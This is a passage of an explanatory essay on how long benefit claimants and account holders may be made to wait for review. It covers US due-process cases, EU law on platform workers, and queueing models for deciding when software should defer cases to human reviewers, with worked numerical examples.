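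Justice Black predicted in his dissent that this protection would hurt the poor. He argued that if an agency cannot stop payments quickly, it will investigate for longer before it starts them, and new applicants will be destitute while they wait. He had no figures, but the danger is real, because a family that has never received welfare has no payments to keep during the dispute.

### Eldridge and the three factors

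Six years later, in *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the U.S. Supreme Court allowed the government to stop disability benefits before a hearing. Eldridge had received them since 1968 for chronic anxiety and back strain. In 1972 a state agency sent him a questionnaire, obtained reports from his doctor and a psychiatric consultant, and concluded that he had recovered. He could object in writing before the payments ended, but could get a hearing only afterwards. He asked for a hearing before the payments ended, as welfare recipients could have, and the Court refused by six votes to two.

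Justice Powell's majority opinion gave the test that American courts still use:

1. The private interest that the government's action affects.
2. The risk that the existing procedure takes this interest away by mistake, and the probable value of more or different procedure.
3. The government's interest, including the money and staff that the extra procedure would need.

Powell counted the length of the wait as part of the private interest. The government admitted that a decision came 10 to 11 months after the request for a hearing. Claimants first had to ask the state agency to reconsider, so the whole wait exceeded a year. Powell accepted that the hardship could be significant, but thought it was smaller than the hardship welfare recipients would face, because disability benefits do not depend on need. A disabled worker may have savings, a working spouse or a pension, and can apply for food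 stamps or welfare.

Figures in the case cast doubt on whether savings could cover the wait. In 1965 the median family of a disabled worker had an income of $2,836 a year and $940 in cash, stocks and bonds. The $940 equaled about four months' income, and the wait was more than twelve months. Brennan, now dissenting, noted that Eldridge's family had lost its house to foreclosure and its furniture to repossession, and that the parents and children slept in one bed. Powell himself had let Eldridge sue before finishing the agency's appeals, because back payment might not repair the damage if the agency was wrong.

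Powell reasoned that doctors' written reports settle most disability cases, so a hearing would prevent fewer errors than in a welfare dispute about whether a witness is telling the truth. The two sides cited reversal rates from 3.3% of all denials to 58.6% of the reconsidered decisions that people appealed. The 3.3% figure leaves out people who won at reconsideration, where the median wait was only two months; including them raises it to 12.2%. The table converts these rates into time without benefits, assuming that people who won at a later stage waited twelve months.

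| Per 1,000 denials | People | Months each | Total months without benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Won at reconsideration | 89 | 2 | 178 |
| Won later | 33 | 12 | 396 |

The 33 people who won later make up about a quarter of the successful claimants but account for about 70% of the months of waiting. A 3.3% error rate therefore looks less reassuring considering how long each error lasted. The rates also exclude people who never appealed. However, claimants could submit new evidence at any stage, and 30% to 40% of appealed cases involved a fresh medical examination, so some of the original denials may have been right when the agency made them.

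The government's interest was mainly financial. Nearly everyone would ask for a hearing if payments continued until it took place, and the government would recover little from those who lost. Powell gave no estimate of the cost, but he warned that money spent on people who are probably ineligible may in the end come from "the pockets of the deserving", a worry similar to Black's.

Powell wrote that typical cases should shape the procedure, "not the rare exceptions", so under this test a family that loses its home has little effect on the result if most families get by. Congress later became more generous than the Court. Since 1984, it has given people whose disability benefits the agency wants to end a full hearing at the reconsideration stage, and it now lets them choose to keep their payments during the appeal, though they may have to repay the money if they lose.

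### The test applied to a frozen account

Suppose a state unemployment office uses fraud software to freeze 1,000 payment accounts, each holding $1,500. Thieves using stolen identities opened 400 of them, and the other 600 belong to genuine claimants. An employee reviews each account after 21 days. The claimants want a review before the freeze or, failing that, a phone call from the office within two days after it.

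**Private interest.** The account holders are out of work, so many have no other income, and rent may come due during a three-week freeze. Their position is closer to that of the families in Goldberg than to Eldridge's. A hold on one doubtful payment, or a two-day freeze, would weigh much less.

Six in ten flags are wrong. Suppose the phone call would clear 450 of the 600 genuine claimants because they can answer questions about their last job. It would cut the wait for those 450 people from 21 days to two.

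**Government's interest.** If the office gave notice and held a hearing before each freeze, the thieves would withdraw all $600,000 from their accounts. Each call after a freeze would cost about $20 in staff time, and perhaps ten thieves would deceive the caller.

| | Frozen days that genuine claimants avoid | Cost to the office | Cost per day avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearing before the freeze | 12,600 | $600,000 | $48 |
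| Phone call within two days | 8,550 | $35,000 | $4 |

Judges don't calculate this way, but the figures suggest how the argument would go. The office has a good reason to freeze accounts before notifying claimants, since a warning would defeat the purpose. But that doesn't justify leaving the accounts unreviewed for 21 days when spending $4 would spare a genuine claimant a day without money. The three factors can support an immediate hold and still count against a long one.

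### How long a later hearing can wait

In *Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation v. Mallen* (1988), the U.S. Supreme Court considered how long a suspended bank official could be made to wait for a hearing and a decision. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures American bank deposits, suspended the president of a small Iowa bank in January 1987, after a grand jury indicted him for making false statements. The law required the FDIC to hold a hearing within 30 days of his request and decide within another 60. He sued before the hearing, and a lower court found the procedure too slow.

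The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. It said courts should weigh three things when judging a delay after a suspension: how important the private interest is and how much the delay harms it, the government's reason for the delay, and how likely it is that the interim decision was a mistake. The justices held that losing one's livelihood is serious, but that an independent grand jury had already found probable cause and depositors needed protection. They therefore found a ninety-day delay acceptable in most cases.

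They also argued that the banker himself might suffer from "excessive haste", because an agency that is still unsure at the deadline may simply leave the suspension in place. This is a fair point about the time officials spend working on the case. The FDIC had set the hearing for 19 days after his request and said it could decide within 30 days of the hearing, so he could have waited about seven weeks.

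The opinion accepts a 90-day wait for the banker but distinguishes an earlier case, Barry v. Barchi (1979), in which New York suspended a horse trainer for 15 days after a drug test on his horse. The trainer was entitled to a hearing almost at once because he would probably have served the whole suspension before getting one. A hold of a few days can therefore leave people less protected in practice than a long one if it always ends before the review.

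American constitutional law does not bind HMRC, but HMRC's holds on child benefit were long by this standard. Eligible families waited roughly as long as the indicted banker would have, though HMRC acted on airline records, which are much weaker evidence than an indictment.

### The 90-day limit in Vermont

After the government ended his disability benefits, Leon Day of Vermont waited 167 days for reconsideration and another 173 for a hearing. The government did not dispute that the law entitled him to a hearing within a reasonable time, or that it had broken the law in his case, but it did dispute what a court could do for other claimants.

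The trial judge examined 77 randomly chosen files. Reconsideration had taken more than 90 days in 27 of them, and all 27 contained periods of unexplained delay. He ordered the government to finish reconsiderations in Vermont within 90 days and to hold hearings within 90 days of a request, with exceptions for delays from causes such as gathering new medical evidence. If officials missed the limits, they had to pay interim benefits, which they could reclaim from claimants who lost.

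In *Heckler v. Day* (1984), the U.S. Supreme Court voted five to four to strike down court-ordered deadlines for deciding disability claims. The majority's main reason was that Congress had considered bills with such deadlines almost every year since 1975 and had always rejected them, for fear that faster decisions would be worse. Congress had set a 90-day limit for other disputes in the Supplemental Security Income program but exempted disability cases. The majority also accepted the government's argument that different deadlines in different states would force it to move staff around the country, which would have shifted delay to claimants elsewhere.

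Justice Marshall, for the four dissenters, replied that this had not happened. In the 28 months since the hearing deadline took effect, the government had missed it in one case, without moving any staff to Vermont. The government's policy was already to hold hearings within 90 days. The majority thought this irrelevant, because Congress had made its choice. The majority did leave judges free to act in individual cases of unreasonable delay, so a claimant with the time and a lawyer can still sue over her own wait.

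### Do deadlines produce hurried decisions?

Congress's fear had some basis. A House subcommittee's staff reported in 1981 that disability offices in New York and New Jersey had rushed cases "at the expense of quality", with the tacit consent of the regional Social Security office, and had still not recovered. This evidence concerns pressure for speed rather than a legal deadline, and the Court's quotation from the report contains no error rates. According to Marshall, the government said that same year that it could meet its own proposed time limits without significantly more resources or less accuracy. In 1980, however, it had warned Congress that tight budgets and rising workloads might prevent it from always meeting limits.

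Figures in the majority opinion show why a national deadline would have been harder to meet than Vermont's. In 1983 about 800 judges received over 320,000 hearing requests a year, or about 400 each, and had a record average of 221 cases pending. By Little's law, the average wait was about 200 days. To cut it to 90 days, each judge would have had to reduce pending cases to 99 by deciding 122 cases on top of the year's intake.

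With no extra staff and 2,000 working hours per judge, clearing those cases within a year would have cut the time per case from five hours to less than four and put quality at real risk. Once the backlog was gone, each judge would again have had five hours for each of 400 cases a year. An office that keeps up with its intake does the same amount of work whether people wait 90 days or 200, so it needs extra capacity mainly while it clears its backlog. Only an office that receives more cases than it can decide, like the insurer with two clinicians, would have to hurry every year.

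The cause of the delay matters too. In Vermont the files had lain idle for no recorded reason, and moving them sooner did not leave anyone less time to judge them. The 90-day limit applied to hearings but not to the decisions that followed, so judges could take as long as they needed to decide. Nobody reported whether accuracy changed, so the 28 months show that the deadline was feasible but not that it was harmless.

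The interim payments were the best protection against hurried decisions, because an office that missed the deadline could pay the claimant and keep working on the case. Similarly, an American bank can take longer over a disputed payment if it credits the customer first. Some money would have gone to people who lost and could not repay it, but claimants won 56% of the hearings in the Vermont record. The Supreme Court did not rule on whether a judge may order such payments, because the payment order depended on deadlines the Court had struck down.

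### A reasonable time in Europe

European law includes a general right to timely proceedings, which American disability claimants get only from a particular statute. Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights entitles people to a hearing "within a reasonable time" when a court determines their civil rights or a criminal charge, and this covers many disputes over benefits. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights adds a similar right for people dealing with the EU's own institutions.

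When the European Court of Human Rights decides whether proceedings took too long, it considers how complex the case is, how the applicant and the authorities behaved, and what is at stake for the applicant. It sets no fixed time limit. In X v. France (1992), a man who had contracted HIV from blood transfusions sought compensation from the state and died before the case ended. The court found that just over two years was too long given his short life expectancy, though it has accepted longer proceedings in ordinary disputes.

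Under the European test, urgency shortens the permitted wait, as the private interest does in Eldridge. However, courts usually apply the test after the delay has happened, and they often award money for it. The test also does not settle who should have the disputed benefit in the meantime, which was the central question in Goldberg.

### Human review for platform workers

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers decisions made solely by automated means that have legal or similarly significant effects, such as the refusal of an online loan application. When the article allows such a decision on the basis of a contract or consent, the person affected can obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. The article sets no time limit for the review.

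Article 12 of the GDPR comes closest to setting a deadline for human review. A company must tell the person what action it has taken on her request without undue delay and within one month, which it can extend by two months if requests are complex or numerous. On a strict reading, it must finish the review in that time, because the review is the action she asked for. But a company could argue that it only has to tell her it has passed her case to an employee. Even on the strict reading, a blocked account could stay blocked for three months.

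The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024) on platform work covers companies that organize work through apps, such as ride-hailing and food delivery. The National Law Review describes two protections that bear on delay. Only a human may decide to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account, and the platform must reply in writing within two weeks if a worker challenges a decision.

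When a person must make the decision, a driver flagged by software can keep working until someone has reviewed her case, so a queue at the platform no longer costs her any income. If the flag concerns dangerous driving, however, the wait exposes passengers to risk for longer, and the platform needs someone on duty who can decide within minutes. The requirement does little to protect drivers if, as at HMRC, employees approve flags without the evidence they need.

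The two-week limit matters once the person has decided against the worker. A courier who earns €500 a week would lose €1,000 before the platform had to answer her. Two weeks is still much shorter than the GDPR's one month, and the worker gets a reply on the substance of her challenge. But according to the National Law Review, independent contractors don't have the same rights to an explanation and a contact person. Many couriers and drivers are independent contractors.

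Member states have until December 2, 2026, to write the directive into national law, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2831* (2024). A review is due by December 2029. Because the directive sets minimum standards, a national parliament could add what the Vermont judge ordered and require a platform that misses the two-week deadline to reopen the account or pay the worker until it replies.

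## Putting the cost of the queue into the decision to defer

Judges use words to weigh the harm of waiting against the risk of a mistake, usually for one kind of case at a time. Software that chooses which cases to defer makes the same comparison thousands of times a day, so its designers have to assign numbers to both. For decades they used a constant for human review, whether the queue was empty or months long.

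### Chow's rule

C. K. Chow published two papers, in 1957 and 1970, on when a character-reading machine should decline to answer. The rule named after him defers a case if the expected cost of the best automated decision exceeds a fixed cost of review. Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, trace the research on deferral back to these papers and liken the fixed cost to a fee that a platform pays an outside reviewer for each post.

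Suppose a bank's software estimates a 30% chance that a £1,000 payment is fraudulent. Releasing it costs 0.3 × £1,000 = £300 on average. Blocking a genuine payment does £400 of harm because the customer loses the purchase, so blocking this one costs 0.7 × £400 = £280 on average and is the better automated decision. If a review takes £10 of staff time and the reviewer is always right, Chow's rule defers the payment. It would defer every £1,000 payment with a fraud chance between 1% and 97.5%.

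### Adding the wait

A bank that holds the payment also makes a genuine customer wait. If each day does her £20 of harm, and a fraudster's wait counts for nothing, then:

cost of holding for review = labor + chance the case is legitimate × daily harm × days

Holding this payment costs £10 plus £14 a day. A two-day hold costs £38, far less than the £280 cost of blocking it, but a 30-day hold costs £430. The break-even wait, at which holding and blocking cost the same, is about 19 days. If the wait will be longer than that, the bank does less harm by blocking the payment at once, even though it will be wrong seven times in ten.

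The wait also changes which payments are worth deferring.

| Wait for review | Defer if the chance of fraud is between |
|---|---|
| None | 1% and 97.5% |
| 2 days | 4.8% and 97.2% |
| 10 days | 17.5% and 95% |
| 19 days | 28.3% and 50% |
| 20 days or more | Never |

As the wait grows, the bank should first stop deferring payments that are almost certainly genuine, since nearly all the customers kept waiting for them are innocent. After 20 days, a hold has done a genuine customer £400 of harm, as much as a block, and the bank has also paid for a review.

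Under release first, the daily harm comes from cases that are not legitimate, so the formula uses their probability instead. It only makes sense where the harm builds up over time, as with a weekly benefit, and not for a scam payment.

Fixed review costs remain common. In *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention*, Singh, Srikantha and Lakhanpal (2026) tested deferral on 15 datasets, including card fraud and hospital records. Their software checks which of two possible answers it can rule out, acts if exactly one remains, and defers if both or neither do. They also derive the highest review cost at which deferral still saves money. This limit is the average saving from fewer errors divided by the share of cases deferred. If deferral cut the average cost of errors from £20 to £8 per payment and the software deferred 15% of payments, the limit would be £12 / 0.15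 = £80 per review. If each review required £10 of labor and each day of waiting cost £14, a bank would reach that limit after five days.

### What one more case does to everyone else

The 19 days count only one customer's wait. Her case also takes up time that reviewers could have spent on others, and the extra waiting this causes is the congestion cost. It follows from the formula for the average time to a decision, 1 / (capacity − arrivals). One more case a day adds waiting in two ways:

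1. The new case spends 1 / (capacity − arrivals) days in the system itself.
2. It lengthens the time of every other case by about 1 / (capacity − arrivals)² days, and there are as many of those as there are arrivals.

The sum simplifies to:

extra waiting per additional daily case = capacity / (capacity − arrivals)²

With a capacity of 100 cases a day, the extra waiting in person-days is:

| Arrivals per day | Own time | Extra waiting for others | Total |
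|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 95 | 0.2 | 3.8 | 4 |
| 99 | 1 | 99 | 100 |

The last row holds only for a small increase, such as one more case every few months. A full extra case every day would bring arrivals up to capacity, and the queue would never settle at a steady length.

At 99 arrivals a day, holding the £1,000 payment costs £24 if the bank counts only that customer, made up of £10 of labor and £14 for her day's wait. If the other cases resemble hers, the full cost, including the delay to other customers, is £10 + 100 × £14 = £1,410, five times the cost of a block. The two costs are equal at about 97.7 arrivals a day, when the average time to a decision is only ten or eleven hours. Holding the payment would be worthwhile for a wait of up to 19 days if only her interests counted, but the delay to everyone in the queue reduces that limit to less than a day.

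Facebook's planners saw the same steep rise in a simulation. *QUEST* (Makhijani, Shah and colleagues, 2021) describes the simulator the company built to plan its review teams. In one example, moving a queue of posts to the reviewers in Texas raises their work from 1,601 to 1,653 hours, out of 1,660 available. The average time to a decision rises from 189 seconds to 1,343 (about three minutes to 22). Spare time falls from 59 hours to seven, a factor of about 8.4, and the simple formula predicts that the time to a decision will rise by the same factor. In the simulation it rose by a factor of 7.1, reasonably close to the prediction.

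The simple formula does less well if some reviews take much longer than others. *Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026) uses a more general formula, in which the wait before a review is proportional to (1 + v) / 2, where v is the variance of review times divided by the square of their average. The simple formula assumes that v is 1. If all reviews took equally long, v would be 0 and the wait would halve. If a few took very long and v were 4, the wait would be two and a half times as long with the same average workload. Software defers the cases that are difficult for it, and their review times may well vary more than those of ordinary cases.

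In a temporary surge, the delay that one more case causes depends on how long the backlog will last. The team in the earlier example can decide 100 cases a day and receives 110 for 30 days, then 90 a day until it clears its backlog on day 60. An extra case on the first day takes a hundredth of a day of the team's time, so each of the 6,000 people who arrive before the backlog clears waits that much longer, for a total of 60 person-days. An extra case on day 30, when the queue is longest, delays only the 2,700 people still to come, so it adds 27 person-days plus its own three-day wait. Deferrals therefore do the most harm early in a surge, when the queue is still short.

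### BACID, an algorithm that charges for the queue

Social media platforms often use two fixed thresholds. Software removes posts above the upper one, leaves up those below the lower one, and defers everything in between. Lykouris and Weng object that such thresholds ignore how many reviewers are free. Their alternative, BACID, uses the queue as the price of a review. It sorts posts into types that the software can recognize, and handles each new post as follows:

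1. It estimates the average harm per minute of leaving this type of post up and of taking it down, and applies the less harmful option at once.
2. It multiplies the harm of that option by the number of minutes for which people will look at the post. This is the expected loss without review.
3. It scales the loss down by a fixed factor and compares it with the number of posts of the same type already waiting. It defers the post only if the scaled loss is at least as large.
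4. When a reviewer is free, it multiplies the number waiting in each type by the speed at which reviewers handle that type. The reviewer gets the oldest post of the type with the highest result.
5. If the reviewer finds that the first decision was wrong, the platform reverses it.

The interim treatment in BACID is therefore the software's best guess, which means release first for some types and hold first for others.

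Suppose a platform has two types of posts, and each post has an audience for 1,250 minutes (about 21 hours). Each minute that a harmful post is online or a harmless one is hidden does one unit of harm. The factor that Lykouris and Weng recommend is 1 / √(number of types × longest lifetime), which is 1/50 here.

| Type of post | Loss without review | Scaled loss | Defer while the number waiting is |
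|---|---|---|---|
| 40% harmful | 500 | 10 | 10 or fewer |
| 4% harmful | 50 | 1 | 1 or none |
| 4% harmful, but 20 times as harmful | 1,000 | 20 | 20 or fewer |

In the last row, the rare harmful posts in the second type are much worse. The software is still fairly sure that any one post of this type is harmless, but the type should now get more reviews than the uncertain one. A rule that defers only borderline cases would not send posts of this type to review.

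Lykouris and Weng measure performance by regret, the average loss beyond that of an ideal planner who has the same reviewers but gets each review instantly. In their example, one post arrives every minute and the reviewers can handle half of them. The planner has half the posts reviewed, which leaves half of the possible loss. Relying on software alone results in all of it. Deferring every post makes the queue grow until reviewers are opening posts that nobody looks at any more, and results in at least two thirds of the possible loss. With either of these policies, regret can grow in proportion to how long posts keep their audience. BACID's regret grows at most with the square root of that time, so when posts last four times as long, the limit on its regret doubles. No fixed rule of this kind can guarantee slower growth.

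Another simulation used a team that had nine reviewers for 4,000 of every 5,000 periods and two for the rest, and could never review every post. BACID's regret stayed close to zero. The regret of policies that ignored the queue rose steadily as the lifetime of posts increased, even for a policy that knew the arrival rates and staffing in advance.

BACID bases the penalty for deferring a post on the current queue, so in a surge the penalty is too low for the first deferrals. It also assumes that reviewers are always right and that a post does the same harm every minute until people lose interest.

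A further version deals with software that still has to learn which types of post are harmful. It learns only from reviewed posts, so it can't learn about a type that is never reviewed. In one example, 95% of videos were harmful, but the queue of text posts was always longer, so reviewers saw no videos and the software left them all up. Lykouris and Weng's solution is to send posts from poorly understood types to the front of the queue, one at a time. A review can therefore improve later automated decisions as well as correct a single mistake.

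### Which waiting case to review first

The harm of leaving a case in the queue can change while it waits. In *Scheduling in Queueing Systems with Uncertain and Evolving Holding Costs* (2025), Gocmen, Lykouris and colleagues, some of them at Meta, study the order in which to review posts when nobody knows in advance which ones will become popular.

In their example, one text post and one video arrive in each period, and there is time for only one review. Each text post does two units of harm in each of five periods. Each video does three units in its first period. After that, half of the videos do no more harm, and the other half go viral and do six units in each of the next four periods.

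A platform that reviews the post doing the most harm now picks the video, which does three units of harm compared with two for the text. If it goes by expected total harm, it also picks the video, with 15 units compared with ten. Either way, it spends every review on a video, and each text does its full ten units of harm. If it waits one period instead, it can see which videos are going viral. Each video does three units of harm during the wait, but the platform needs to review only half of them and can use the other reviews for texts. Half of the texts still do ten units, so the average loss per period falls from ten to eight.

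Their method puts a price on a slot in the reviewers' time and reviews a post when waiting would be expected to cost more. A simpler version ranks posts by:

chance of a breach × (recent views + predicted future views, up to a cap)

The cap keeps a post with only a small chance of reaching millions of people from moving ahead in the queue today, because reviewers can still catch it if its views start to climb. In simulations that combined real YouTube view histories with invented probabilities of a breach, this ranking reduced views of harmful posts by at least 3.6% compared with existing methods. The platform also needed 11% to 20% fewer reviewer hours to prevent the same number of harmful views. These gains come only from the order of review, and they depend on being able to observe how the harm develops. A platform can count views every hour, but a benefit office usually can't see a family's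 rent arrears growing.

### Thresholds that move with the backlog

Two papers from 2026 work out how the threshold for deferral should change as the queue grows. Saketos and colleagues study a language model that passes some questions to human experts. They set a penalty of 1 for a wrong answer, 0.25 for a review, and 0.03 per round for each waiting question. With those penalties, Chow's rule would defer any answer with less than a 75% chance of being right. But the experts have only a 35% chance of finishing a question in any round, so a deferred question will probably have to wait. That lowers the threshold to at most 69%, even when the queue is empty, and it falls further as the queue grows. An answer with a 65% chance of being right may therefore be reviewed when the queue is short but go out unchecked when it is long.

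The algorithm learns how reliable the model is from the experts' reviews. Until it has enough of them, it assumes the model is worse than it looks, so it defers more often early on. The model answered each question 20 times, and the share of matching answers served as its confidence score. On a set of medical exam questions, the larger of two models was right only 79% of the time when all its answers matched, and the smaller 68%. A rule that took the confidence score at face value had 20 to 65 times the regret of the best version of the algorithm. On the mathematics questions, where the score was more informative, that rule worked about as well as the basic algorithm over 100,000 questions.

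Taking the queue into account brought no benefit when experts finished each question before the next arrived. When they were slower, rules that ignored the queue generally did much worse. The experts were simulated and the researchers chose how heavily to penalize waiting, so the experiments test the algorithm but don't measure how much harm waiting does.

The other model, from *Operating Imperfect AI* (Wang and Rachev, 2026), allows for software that sometimes becomes less reliable. It defers a case if the expected cost of an automated error exceeds the cost of a review plus the cost of one more case in the queue. The threshold for deferral therefore rises with the backlog. It falls during periods when the software makes more errors, provided those errors matter more than the extra congestion.

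In the paper's simulation, a platform receives ten posts a minute and has five reviewers, each of whom handles 1.2 a minute. Their combined capacity is therefore six a minute, although the paper gives it as 7.5.

| Policy | Average cost | Cases with reviewers or waiting | Severe errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed threshold | 58.37 | 0.22 | 40.85% |
| Threshold moves with the queue | 27.00 | 5.78 | 4.65% |
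| Threshold moves with the queue and the software's reliability | 26.05 | 6.14 | 2.54% |

About 97% of the reduction in cost comes from taking the queue into account, but the fixed threshold is a weak baseline. It left an average of 0.22 cases in the system, so the five reviewers were busy only about 4% of the time. Wang and Rachev criticize the fixed policy partly for building up massive queues, although their table shows that it sent reviewers almost nothing. A fixed threshold that kept reviewers reasonably busy would probably have closed much of the gap.

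### Whose cost goes into the formula

In the payment example, the £20 a day stood for harm to the customer. In practice, the organization that runs the software usually chooses the figure. Wang and Rachev describe the cost of delay as regulatory penalties or lost revenue, for example from customers who leave. A British bank might use the interest it owes on a delayed payment. At 20% a year, that is 55p a day on £1,000, which would raise the break-even wait from 19 days to about 700. British law would still limit the hold to four business days, but many other kinds of hold have no such limit.

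Lost business is a rough guide to the harm of waiting when people can go elsewhere. Someone on benefits or in immigration detention can't, so an agency that counted only its own losses would put the cost of her wait close to zero. It could then keep her waiting for months even if it followed the mathematics exactly.

A regulator could set the figure instead and make the operator pay it. If a bank had to pay each genuine customer £20 for every day it held her payment, its own break-even wait would match hers. The charge would also have to cover wrongful blocks, or the bank could avoid it by refusing doubtful payments immediately. Bank of America's filter created a similar shortcut, because the bank no longer had to give provisional credit when a report was rejected.

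The people affected could also help set the figure for the cost of delay. They should be asked what a day's delay would do to them, because asking what they would pay to avoid it would favor those with money to spare. Research on disability applicants has estimated the earnings they lose through delay, but such evidence is rare and leaves out much of the harm. An average loss of £20 a day may also come from 19 customers who lose £5 and one who loses £305. A bank that asks what each delayed payment is for could identify that customer and review their payment first.

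### The same case on a busy day

A threshold that changes with the queue treats identical cases differently. At 90 arrivals a day, the bank in the example holds the £1,000 payment and, if it is genuine, releases it after a couple of hours on average. At 99 arrivals a day, it blocks the same payment because more other people have suspicious payments.

A fixed threshold also treats people unequally, because they wait longer on busy days, but the inequality is smaller. Under a fixed threshold, a genuine customer on the busy day loses about £20 from a one-day wait. Under the moving threshold she loses £400 so that the others in the queue avoid 99 person-days of waiting, worth about £14 each. The total harm is lower, because £1,410 is more than £280. Whether that justifies the block depends on whether many small losses can outweigh one large loss to someone else. The argument for the moving threshold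 is stronger if some people in the queue would lose their homes because of the extra day.

If a platform keeps a separate queue for each language and has few reviewers for some languages, the queues for those languages will be longer and the software will decide more of the posts in them without human review. People who write in those languages would then face more automated mistakes every day, not just on busy days.

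The bank can soften the effect by letting blocked customers object. Suppose it blocks 100 such payments, 70 of them genuine, and 56 of the genuine customers but only three fraudsters object. Reviewers then have 59 cases instead of 100, and 95% of them are genuine. But the other 14 genuine customers get no review, and HMRC's experience suggests that some people who fail to respond are eligible.

### Reviewers in a hurry

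The three models of when to defer assume that the human reviewer is always right. Singh and colleagues allow for mistakes by adding the reviewer's error rate times the cost of the error to the cost of deferral. For the £1,000 payment, each percentage point of reviewer error adds £5.80 to that cost. After a two-day hold, review is still better than a block if reviewers are wrong less than 42% of the time. After 15 days, the error rate must be below about 10% for review to be worthwhile.

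Error rates may also rise as the queue grows. Bartolucci and Vivo show mathematically that under congestion it is rational for a team to check fewer of the software's outputs and spend less time on those it does check, because each minute delays everyone else. Only measurements of real reviewers could show how large the effect is. If it is large, a long queue is more harmful than these models assume, and the threshold should move further.

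Hurrying reviews can lengthen the queue, because mistakes lead to complaints and appeals. Suppose a careful review takes ten minutes and 2% of decisions later need an hour of correction, for an average of 11.2 minutes per case. If reviewers cut the review to five minutes and 15% of decisions need correction, the average rises to 14 minutes.

### Filling the queue on purpose

Fraudsters can exploit a predictable threshold. A £1,000 payment with a 25% chance of fraud costs £250 to release and £300 to block, so the software releases it if the queue is too long for a review. At 90 arrivals a day, the bank would hold the payment for review. But a fraudster could add nine small suspicious payments a day, pushing arrivals to 99, and the £1,000 payment would then go through unchecked. Brazil's Pix system may have a similar weakness, because a payment settles if no analyst decides in time.

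The models assume that the threshold does not affect which cases arrive. Wang and Rachev allow for attacks that make the software less reliable, but these attacks start at random, regardless of the threshold. None of the models includes a person who watches the threshold and adapts to it.

A bank could limit how many flagged payments one person can put in the queue, though a fraudster with many stolen accounts could get around that. It could also review a random share of the payments it would otherwise release, even on busy days, which would make flooding the queue less reliable. The software needs some of those reviews to learn from anyway. When the queue is long, the bank could have the software treat releasing fraud as a worse error, to account for the attempts that an easy release would attract.

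### Minimum reviews and more reviewers

Some cases are serious enough that a person should decide them however long the queue is. Lawmakers already require a human decision in some of these cases, such as the suspension of a platform worker's account in the EU. Wang and Rachev's model includes a similar rule that the software must never decide cases above a certain level of risk.

If the cases that require a person exceed the reviewers' capacity on average, it can be proved that either the queue grows without limit or the software decides some of those cases itself. No threshold for deferring cases can avoid this, so the operator has to hire more reviewers or accept fewer cases.

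A review team can fall behind even when its average workload is below its capacity. Suppose a team can review 100 cases a day. On normal days 70 cases need review, but 150 do when the software is unreliable, which is 20% of the time. The average is 86 a day, so the team can keep up in the long run. But five bad days in a row leave a backlog of 250 cases, which takes more than eight normal days to clear because the team can review only 30 more cases a day than come in.

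More reviewers can also make the moving threshold largely unnecessary. Suppose each unit of daily capacity costs £10 and each person-day of waiting costs £14. With 99 arrivals a day, the total cost of labor and waiting is lowest at a daily capacity of about 111.

| Capacity | Labor per day | Waiting per day | Total | Average time to a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | £1,000 | £1,386 | £2,386 | 1 day |
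| 111 | £1,110 | £116 | £1,226 | 2 hours |

At a capacity of 111, one more case costs about £21 in labor and waiting, so the bank can review the £1,000 payment instead of blocking it. A bank that counts only the interest it owes, about 38p per person-day, would stop adding capacity at about 101, with an average time of half a day. In this case, the value the bank puts on waiting determines how many reviewers it hires as well as which cases they see.
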